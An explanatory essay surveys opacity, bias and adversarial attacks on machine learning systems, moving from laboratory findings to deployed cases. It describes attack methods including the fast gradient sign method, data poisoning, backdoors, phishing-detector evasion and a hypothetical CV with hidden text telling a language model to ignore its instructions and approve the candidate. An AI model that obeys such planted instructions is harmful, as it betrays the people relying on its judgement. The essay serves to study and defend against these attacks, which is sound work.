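# Opacity, Bias and Adversarial Influence in AI: From Laboratory Findings to Deployed Systems

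## What the three failures are and what counts as evidence of them

Opacity, bias and susceptibility to adversarial influence are three weaknesses of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, produces a model, which is a program whose rules for turning inputs into outputs come from many examples instead of from a programmer. Some models predict or classify, such as those banks use to score loan applicants. Others, such as the large language models behind chatbots, generate text. For years researchers studied the three weaknesses mainly in academic papers, on models that were used for few real decisions. Banks, public agencies, police forces and millions of private users now rely on the same kinds of model in deployed systems. A deployed system is a model in use on real cases, together with the software, settings and people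 around it.

A system is opaque when affected people, users or overseers cannot find out how it works or why it gave a result. For example, a person whom a lender turns down because of a credit score knows the result and roughly what information went into it, but has no way to learn which pieces of information counted, or how much. Bias is a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outcomes that its task does not justify, as when a face recognition system that police use returns false matches more often for one group than for another. Adversarial influence is any deliberate manipulation of a system through its inputs, its training data or the content it reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes the case of a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs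 to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell argued that people had been using the word "opacity" for three problems: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model. The main reason to distinguish these problems is that they need different remedies.

When opacity comes from secrecy, the operator could explain the system but chooses not to. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a commentary on Burrell's paper, gives the example of Google's page-ranking algorithm and two reasons for hiding it. Competitors could copy a published algorithm, and people who knew its rules could game it by supplying whatever data scores well. Because people create this kind of opacity, legislators can undo it by changing the secrecy laws.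 Where full disclosure would make a system less accurate, they can instead appoint auditors to inspect it on the public's behalf.

Publishing source code would by itself do little to inform most people, because few can read it. Someone who received the entire program behind a benefits decision would probably still not know why the agency refused the claim. Education helps, and so do intermediaries such as journalists with enough training to explain a system to the public.

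Complexity is the hardest source of opacity to remove. Even the engineers who built a model often cannot say which rule produced a result, because the rules came from training on an enormous number of examples and are not in a form that a person can read. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, may not reveal what caused a particular output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the argument to the training process. It argues that neural networks share properties with complex natural systems that limit what researchers can understand about how the networks learn: small differences at the start can grow large, effects feed back on their causes, and a part behaves differently in different surroundings.

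Language models count as opaque whatever their makers disclose. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes them as opaque both in practice and in principle, and lists the risks to their users: unpredictable behaviour, lower trust, weaker control, and possibly a charge of negligence if a user could have foreseen a dangerous result. Researchers have techniques for explaining models after the fact, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that many of these build a second, intelligible model that mimics the first one's results, and the second model can match those results without working the same way.

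### Bias, and how an average hides it

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for investigation. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 honest claimants, none of whom the model should flag.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 2% | 12% | 3% |
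| Share judged correctly | 98% | 88% | 97% |

The agency can truthfully report that its system judges 97% of honest claimants correctly, but an honest person in group B is six times as likely to be misjudged as an honest person in group A. The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%), so the smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the overall rate. If group B made up 1% of claimants instead of 10%, its 12% error rate would raise the overall rate only from 2% to 2.1%.

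Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps detect bias but can still miss it. A system could be wrong about 5% of people in each group, with its errors being missed fraud in one group and false accusations in the other.

Error rates also require knowing the right answer, which is often impossible. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but it can compare the share of each group that gets a loan. A gap in outcomes is easier to measure than a gap in error rates but harder to interpret, because the groups may differ in something legitimately relevant to the task. A breast cancer service is not biased just because it refers more women than men for treatment. US discrimination law uses the term "disparate impact" for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. Statisticians also test for calibration, which requires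 that among people with the same risk score, the predicted outcome occurs at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score can still have a higher false alarm rate for one group, so calling a system "unbiased" means little without specifying the measure.

Bias can enter well before any decision, and the best-known route is training data. A model that has seen few examples from one group will usually do worse on that group. It may also rely on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* mentions models that mistook huskies for wolves when the picture had snow in the background. With people, the pattern might be a postcode. Where the examples record past human decisions, the model can reproduce any prejudice in them. In *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine, Hatherley (2023) warns that medical systems could widen disparities in care by taking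 on the biases of their designers and societies.

What a model predicts matters as much as the data. The agency wants to find fraud, but it has no record of fraud itself, only of claims that investigators examined and corrected. If investigators used to look harder at group B, that group's record will look worse. A model that predicts the record perfectly will reproduce this difference, even if it is trained on more data of the same kind.

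Settings also affect error rates. A risk model produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score triggers action. If honest people in group B tend to score somewhat higher, a single threshold for everyone could yield the 2% and 12% in the table. Raising it might cut those figures to 0.5% and 2% without any change to the model, though the system would miss more fraud. In face recognition, the match threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people absent from the database that still return a match above the threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold to get more leads raises that rate, so the same model can work tolerably in one office and badly in another.

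### Where an attacker acts

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether they occur during a model's training or while it is in use.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. Given an image x and a wrong label t, the classic method searches for the smallest change δ such that the model assigns the label t to x + δ. A person may not notice the change. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals. Recent methods can typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 tries by submitting inputs and observing the model's answers.

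In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and a spam filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail. Damage that broad tends to show up in a model's accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and gives them a false label, and the model then misclassifies images that carry the patch but classifies others normally.

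The attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, email or file, and a language model that reads them may obey. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. Without needing access to the recruiter's system, one candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

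### Why language models mix up data and instructions

Telephone networks once had a version of this problem. Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, explains that engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel so that whistling no longer worked, and that this fix became standard in the 1980s.

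A language model takes in all its text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. The developer's instruction, the user's question and a stranger's CV all arrive in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism makes one passage a command and another only material to work on.

Schneier groups prompt injection with older attacks that pass data off as commands, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix exists. With the right kind of query, a database will never treat what a visitor typed as a command. Developers of language models can make attacks harder by labelling untrusted text or training the model to give priority to genuine instructions, but these measures still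 depend on the model predicting correctly every time. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a complete fix. On this view, restricting what the system around the model permits is sounder protection. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can take actions such as browsing, sending messages or running code, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its tools.

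### Four levels of evidence

A weakness can be real and have hurt no one so far. Evidence of failure comes at four levels:

1. In a laboratory, researchers have produced the failure under conditions they control.
2. In a working product, someone has produced it by deliberately testing or attacking a system that people actually use.
3. In ordinary use, the failure has turned up in real errors or real attempted attacks that no researcher staged.
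4. In harm to identified people, a record ties the failure to damage that particular people suffered.

A similar scale already exists for attacks. The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for the techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, which helps them prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The scale suits security staff, who mostly need to know what attackers do. It leaves out bias and has no separate grade for harm, so a technique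 can count as realized whether the incident caused serious harm or none.

Evidence at a higher level doesn't automatically include the levels below it. A court may establish that a system wronged someone even though nobody knows what went wrong inside the model. Similarly, researchers may explain a mechanism exactly without establishing whether the conditions it requires ever arise outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers bypassed the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and studying the imitation. They classify this as a demonstration by researchers, distinct from attacks in the wild.

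None of the four levels measures how common a failure is. Prevalence requires a count and a total to divide it by, and the total is usually missing. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. That is good evidence from ordinary use, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of honest checks, and the attempts may not have succeeded. In another case from the same taxonomy, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. That total excludes pages that fooled the detector outright. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) deliberately studied attempts and successes separately. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden instructions, and tested in other experiments whether models obeyed them.

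### How opacity shelters bias and attacks

The twelve honest people whom the imaginary agency flagged in group B each see only their own letter. The gap between 2% and 12% appears only in the full set of decisions, sorted by group and checked against the right answers, which only the agency might have. Secrecy alone can hide this kind of bias, even when the model is simple. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the same concern, that systems may unfairly target certain populations while their opacity keeps anyone from finding out.

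Complexity plays a larger part in hiding attacks. A backdoor barely changes ordinary performance figures because it affects only inputs that carry its trigger. Inspecting the model may not help either, since Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An attack can also cause bias. Researchers have designed poisoning attacks that make a model fail for a whole subpopulation whose members share certain features. There are also trade-offs between making a model robust to attack and guaranteeing fairness between groups, so fixing one problem can make the other worse.

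Operators who say they need secrecy to prevent gaming have a reasonable argument, because the strongest attacks do exploit knowledge of a model's internals. But an attacker who can submit a thousand trial inputs may not need that knowledge, while a claimant with one letter has no comparable way to probe the system. This kind of secrecy can therefore hinder overseers more than attackers. It also reduces the available evidence of failures. Evidence from ordinary use depends on somebody noticing a failure and tracing it to the system, and evidence of harm depends on this even more. A short list of known victims is therefore weak grounds for thinking that an opaque system has harmed few people.

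## Laboratory findings and why they seemed hypothetical

Most of the best-known early evidence of these weaknesses came from laboratories. A few papers published between 2013 and 2017 shaped thousands of later ones, but the people who built and ran products took little notice. They had some good reasons, but those reasons applied more to particular experiments than to the weaknesses themselves. Failures had already occurred outside the laboratory, in one case about thirty years earlier.

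### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make image classifiers give wrong answers by changing a picture so little that a person could hardly see the difference. They used the search described earlier to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a random selection of altered pictures as ostriches. The method worked on every network and every image they tried.

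The networks withstood random noise better than changes designed to mislead them. When the researchers covered handwritten digits in random noise until people could barely read them, the classifier still identified 51% correctly. It identified none correctly when the researchers made much smaller changes designed to mislead it.

The altered images also fooled models they were not designed to fool. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images in half and trained separate networks on each half. Images altered to fool a network trained on the first half also fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when the researchers enlarged the changes. Random noise of that larger size caused errors only 2.7% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop altered images using their own model and then try them on someone else's.

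Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network could do so well on ordinary tests and so badly on these images. They guessed that such images are extremely rare, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to practically every normal image. They admitted they did not know how often the images occur. If the guess was right, ordinary users were unlikely to come across one by chance, but someone who searched for one might still find it.

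Many researchers suspected that the cause was the complicated, nonlinear way in which neural networks respond to their inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks behave too much like simple linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Their argument led to a quick recipe for an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

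η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- J is the cost, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and throws away the size.
- ε is the amount by which the attacker changes each pixel.
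- η is the resulting pattern of changes, which the attacker adds to x.

Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

A made-up linear model shows why tiny changes to an image are enough to change a model's answer. The model takes 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and gives each a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05. It reports a cat if the total score is above zero. A certain picture of a dog scores −2, which the logistic function converts to a 12% chance of a cat. The attacker adds 0.01 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 together raise it by 5. The score goes from −2 to 3, which means a 95% chance of a cat.

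With only 100 pixels, the same attack would have raised the score by 0.05, and the model would still have classified the picture as a dog. Random changes of the same size would typically have moved even the large picture's score by only about 0.05, because most of them would cancel out. In general, the attack shifts a linear score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. But a viewer judges the picture by how much each pixel changes, which is ε regardless of the number of pixels.

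The formula is only an approximation for real neural networks, but it worked. In the paper's famous example, a network labeled a picture of a panda a "gibbon" after changes about as large as the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could see the changes but could still read the digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues included such images in training, the error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise added instead, it stayed at 86% or more.

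Both papers relied on calculating gradients, which requires the model's weights. Images altered to fool one model could also fool another, which weakened this requirement from the start, but "the attacker needs the whole model" still became a standard reason not to worry.

### Stereotypes in the geometry of words

Early work on bias in language models used word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which software calculates from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The numbers act like map coordinates. Related words lie close together, and the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen".

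*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular word embedding trained on Google News articles, and takes its title from an analogy the embedding produced. To get beyond hand-picked examples, the researchers generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and asked ten American crowd-workers to judge each one. At least half the workers called 29 of the analogies stereotyped, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon", and 72 appropriate, such as "she is to queen as he is to king". The researchers also ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro and skipper were at the "he" end. The order was very similar (a rank correlation of 0.81) in an embedding trained on different text with a different method, so the pattern was not peculiar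 to the Google News articles.

Deleting the words "he" and "she" would not have removed the gender bias. In the word embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the researchers' measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

A year later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories, and psychologists take faster sorting as a sign of a stronger association. The version for embeddings replaces speed with closeness. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, men's names and women's names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, words about careers and words about family). For any target word w:

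s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The size of the bias is then:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y together

Suppose the men's names average 0.04 and the women's names −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then d = 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6, which is a large effect by the conventions of psychology, even though the raw similarities differ only slightly. The test checks whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the names between the two sets many times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears.

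Caliskan and colleagues found that word embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people (described in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, 2018). They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

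This was strong evidence about text and what software learns from it, but an embedding alone doesn't make decisions about people. Neither study measured a difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. Bolukbasi and colleagues did give an example, which they called "hypothetical", of how one might arise. If a search engine used the embedding to rank nearly identical pages of computer science students, it could put John's page above Mary's, because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names. Translation software soon provided a less hypothetical example. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis on fairness, points to similar imprints of historical bias in Google Translate.

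### What "interpretable" was supposed to mean

Research on opacity had a more basic difficulty. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that many papers called their models interpretable but few explained what they meant, and sorted the meanings into two categories.

One kind of interpretability is transparency, or understanding how the model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the weights and follow every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each part of the model have a meaning that someone can put into words. Another weaker sense requires understanding the training method, for example by proving that it will settle on a single solution. The other kind of interpretability consists of explanations after the fact, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism.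 People explain their own decisions this way, since nobody can inspect the workings of their own brain.

A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another, and Lipton used this to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights in a linear model can also mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems.

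Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was correct in the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept asthma patients alive. An accuracy test on the same records could not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who saw the rule would probably have objected. Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when a good test score leaves out something that matters when the model is used.

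Lipton's paper showed why a seller's claim that a product was "interpretable" was hard to check. The argument was conceptual, with no experiments, and did not show that opacity had harmed anyone. But the subject already had practical relevance, because courts were using scores that predict reoffending, as Lipton noted. COMPAS is the best known of these scores.

### Why practitioners discounted the research

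Much of the early work tested models on standard collections of digits and photographs, where mistakes harmed no one, and later research often did the same. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers about attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 80% used benchmark data in their experiments, 63% worked with images, and only 20% experimented on a real machine learning system. Where models did have a role in serious decisions, there was often a person who could in principle overrule them.

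The next objection was that real attackers may not need to make their changes undetectable. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within a small limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They called these "toy games". They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

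The usual example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. But someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind. Subtle changes are also unnecessary for someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past a copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will put up with a badly cropped picture.

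This critique shouldn't reassure readers. An attacker who has no need to hide has more options, so a defence that only stops invisible changes may protect very little. Gilmer and colleagues said that attacks on spam filters and malware detectors were real. They complained that researchers were defending against something else, and not very well, since later work had shown that 18 of the proposed defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

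Researchers also tended to test a model by itself, whereas companies run models inside larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook deals with spam. The first layer of defence checks whether a program is operating the account. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity, such as posting too fast. Models examine the content itself only at the end, and these are the models that researchers usually attack in their papers. A spammer whom the system blocks can't tell which layer was responsible. The response may also vary, from a ban to a test for robots to no visible reaction, so the spammer learns less from trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the system's design but don't measure how much spam gets through.

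Researchers often rate an attack by the number of trial inputs it needs, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which participants had to disguise ten phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) from seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners needed only 320 tries, but that took two experts 42 days. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 tries and finished in 12 days. A criminal would surely prefer the 12-day method, although the usual measure ranks it lower. The contest also showed that the detectors gave little protection against people with some expertise, at least when the detectors returned a score for every attempt.

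In a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued against giving priority to adversarial examples because attackers already had plenty of more common ways to get past detection. That is a sensible way to rank threats, but Berlin was also conceding that attackers were getting through.

### How much access attackers really have

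The objection about access is partly a factual question, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tried to answer in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). In 2023 they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what an outsider could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks.

Full access was rare for evasion attacks, which use altered inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system where an outsider had both the model and a way to submit inputs. The figure rises to 34.6% if the attacker doesn't need the model's internals, but success then depends on the number of tries. The table compares the number of tries that respondents allowed with the number that eleven published attacks needed.

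| Trial inputs | Respondents who set this limit | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice, and that looks right for most of these systems. But 24.1% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 tries, which is enough for ten of the eleven attacks.

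Their findings on data poisoning are similar. Of 16 published attacks, 13 required the attacker to alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents took a share in that range from public sources, since many took almost none of their data from them and some took most of it. The researchers estimate that an attack that needed to alter only 5% could reach about 40% of the systems through public data, though only if the attacker controlled enough of those sources. Nearly half of the respondents also built on models from other organisations, which an attacker might have tampered with earlier.

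The answers describe what respondents believed about their own systems, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher, since attackers can use routes that staff don't know about.

Other surveys asked practitioners for their opinions, which are weaker evidence about the risk itself. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In one, covering 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to an attack on a model. In another, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models. Developers who had not considered the threat could not have judged it to be small, so the low priority that companies gave these attacks is little evidence of how dangerous they are.

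In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that among 12 professionals, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035 on two measures) but not clearly with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and p = 0.056). This is only a hint, because the sample is small and a standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. The pattern is plausible, since the people who build models are usually not the people whose job is to anticipate attacks. Five of the 12 said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. The academic half of the study consisted of 15 students, most of them specialists in information security. Only one had learned about attacks on machine learning from hacking contests,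 which often serve as security training.

### Failures that had already happened

In the late 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sorting of applications. He adjusted it until its scores closely matched those of the human selectors, and by 1982 it was screening all applicants. The program gave lower scores to women and to people with names that looked non-European. Two members of staff eventually alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law on racial discrimination, and in 1988 the commission found that the school had discriminated. As many as 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,500, may have missed an interview because of their sex or origins.

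A person tuned the program's rules by hand, so it did not learn from data in the modern sense. But it became biased in the way people worry that learned models will, by copying past decisions, including their prejudice. The program was not especially complex, and investigators who examined it could see how many points an applicant had lost because of their name. The bias had stayed hidden because applicants could not see the program and the school had not examined its effects. The figure of 60 is an estimate, and the selectors whom the program imitated had presumably shown much the same bias without leaving such a clear record.

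Deliberate manipulation also has a long history outside the laboratory. In the early 2000s, email services adopted filters that learned which words were typical of spam. Spammers misspelled those words, padded their messages with innocent text, and later moved the advertisement into an image, where a text filter could not read it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one of these images, which the spammer drew from scratch to get past the filter, and point out that it is nothing like a normal picture with a few invisible changes. Both sides had money at stake and continually adapted to each other, which laboratory games rarely allow for.

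Credit scoring is a milder case. Lipton pointed out in 2016 that the American company FICO scored borrowers with a simple kind of model, partly because people could interpret it, and that borrowers could raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A borrower could ask for a higher credit limit and go on spending the same amount, which lowers the ratio of debt to available credit. The credit companies even published advice on raising one's score. This is deliberate manipulation of a model through its inputs, though few people would call it an attack, and it can make the scores less accurate.

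Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case involving a system that talked to the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Kakkad and colleagues describe this as poisoning, in which users sent the bot hateful messages and it retrained itself on them. That explanation is probably incomplete, since users could also get Tay to repeat whatever they typed, which produced some of the worst posts. Either way, strangers with no access to the model's internals publicly made a large company's product behave in a way the company had not intended. This happened in the same year that Bolukbasi and colleagues were still describing the harm from biased embeddings as hypothetical.

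The 100 suspicious phishing pages mentioned earlier, from the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, date from July 2022. The attackers had blurred the company's logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20, restyled the company's name on 25 and left the name out on 16. Attackers have used such tricks against software that reads text in images for decades. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient, although they acknowledged that only the attackers could be certain.

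### What was hypothetical, and until when

Automated systems were making biased decisions about people by 1982, attackers were evading learned filters by the early 2000s, and a chatbot was publicly manipulated in 2016. None of this depended on the discoveries of 2013 and 2014. Only a much narrower threat remained hypothetical, that of a real attacker using a model's gradients to make changes nobody can see. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could find no product for which such an attack made sense. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are better evidence that evasion was poorly documented than that it was rare.

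The doubt persists in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as impractical against systems that monitor computer networks for intruders, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and because the features of network traffic are too interdependent for an attacker to change freely. Citing earlier work, it also notes a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used such an attack.

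Gradients may matter less than either side of this debate assumed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which includes an attack on Gmail's file classifier, addresses the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It assumes that such attackers would follow much the same strategy, but would try random changes and keep the ones that worked best. Gradients mainly save computing time by showing where to look. Attackers without them have to make more guesses, and how much that hinders them depends largely on how many guesses the system allows.

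## How wide deployment changes the stakes

Someone who tests a model on 1,000 pictures and finds one mistake will probably call it accurate. An agency that runs the same model a million times a year should expect about a thousand mistakes. Wide use can also concentrate errors on the same people, make attacks more profitable and distort the data that later models learn from.

### Volume

Suppose a face recognition system has a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. If its operators run a million searches for people who are not in the database, about 1,000 will return a false match. If they also run 500 searches for people who are in it, and the system finds all 500, about two-thirds of the matches will be false, even though the system handled 99.9% of the searches for absent people correctly. Real rates vary between products, settings and groups.

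Volume also exposes failures that are too rare to show up in tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines aggregate risk as the probability that n queries, with one answer to each, produce at least one example of some behaviour. If each query independently has the same chance p of producing it, that risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million queries. A developer who tries 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing such advice, but a service that answers ten million queries a day will give it about ten times daily.

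Making more decisions also produces more correct ones. If a system replaces people in making a million decisions and errs at the same rate they did, the number of mistakes doesn't change. It grows when the system makes decisions so easy that institutions make many more of them. For example, a police force can use face recognition to compare every suspect's face with a million photographs, which no force would do by hand.

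### Shared errors

If ten employers each have a 0.5 probability of rejecting a qualified candidate and decide independently, all ten reject the candidate about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If all ten use the same model, all ten reject the candidate half the time. The candidate averages five rejections in both cases, and each employer's figures look the same, so auditing one employer at a time would not reveal the difference. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

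*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring algorithms in real use, with data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The American company pymetrics had applicants play online games and used the results to decide whether to recommend them to employers. Most applicants who applied more than once faced different models, but the models drew on many of the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. A bad session could therefore affect someone's applications throughout that period.

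The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If that rate had applied to every position independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with roughly one in 6,000 expected under the same simple assumption.

When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If decisions were independent, they would have needed to apply for only 10.

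It is harder to say how many of the shared rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection there was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is limited because the experimenters designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and competent employers would often turn down the same weak ones.

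Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, avoided this problem by using tests with known answers. They compared commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three at a time, on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken commands, the three products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Some cases may be harder for any system, though the researchers had no trouble labelling the examples they looked at.

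Updates did little for the cases that all three products got wrong. When one product improved, these cases made up 27% of its earlier errors but, on average, only 10% of the errors it fixed. Most of the benefit went to people who could already have used another product.

### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Shared errors can hurt employers as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that, under fairly general conditions, two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same more accurate algorithm and both end up with worse hires than before.

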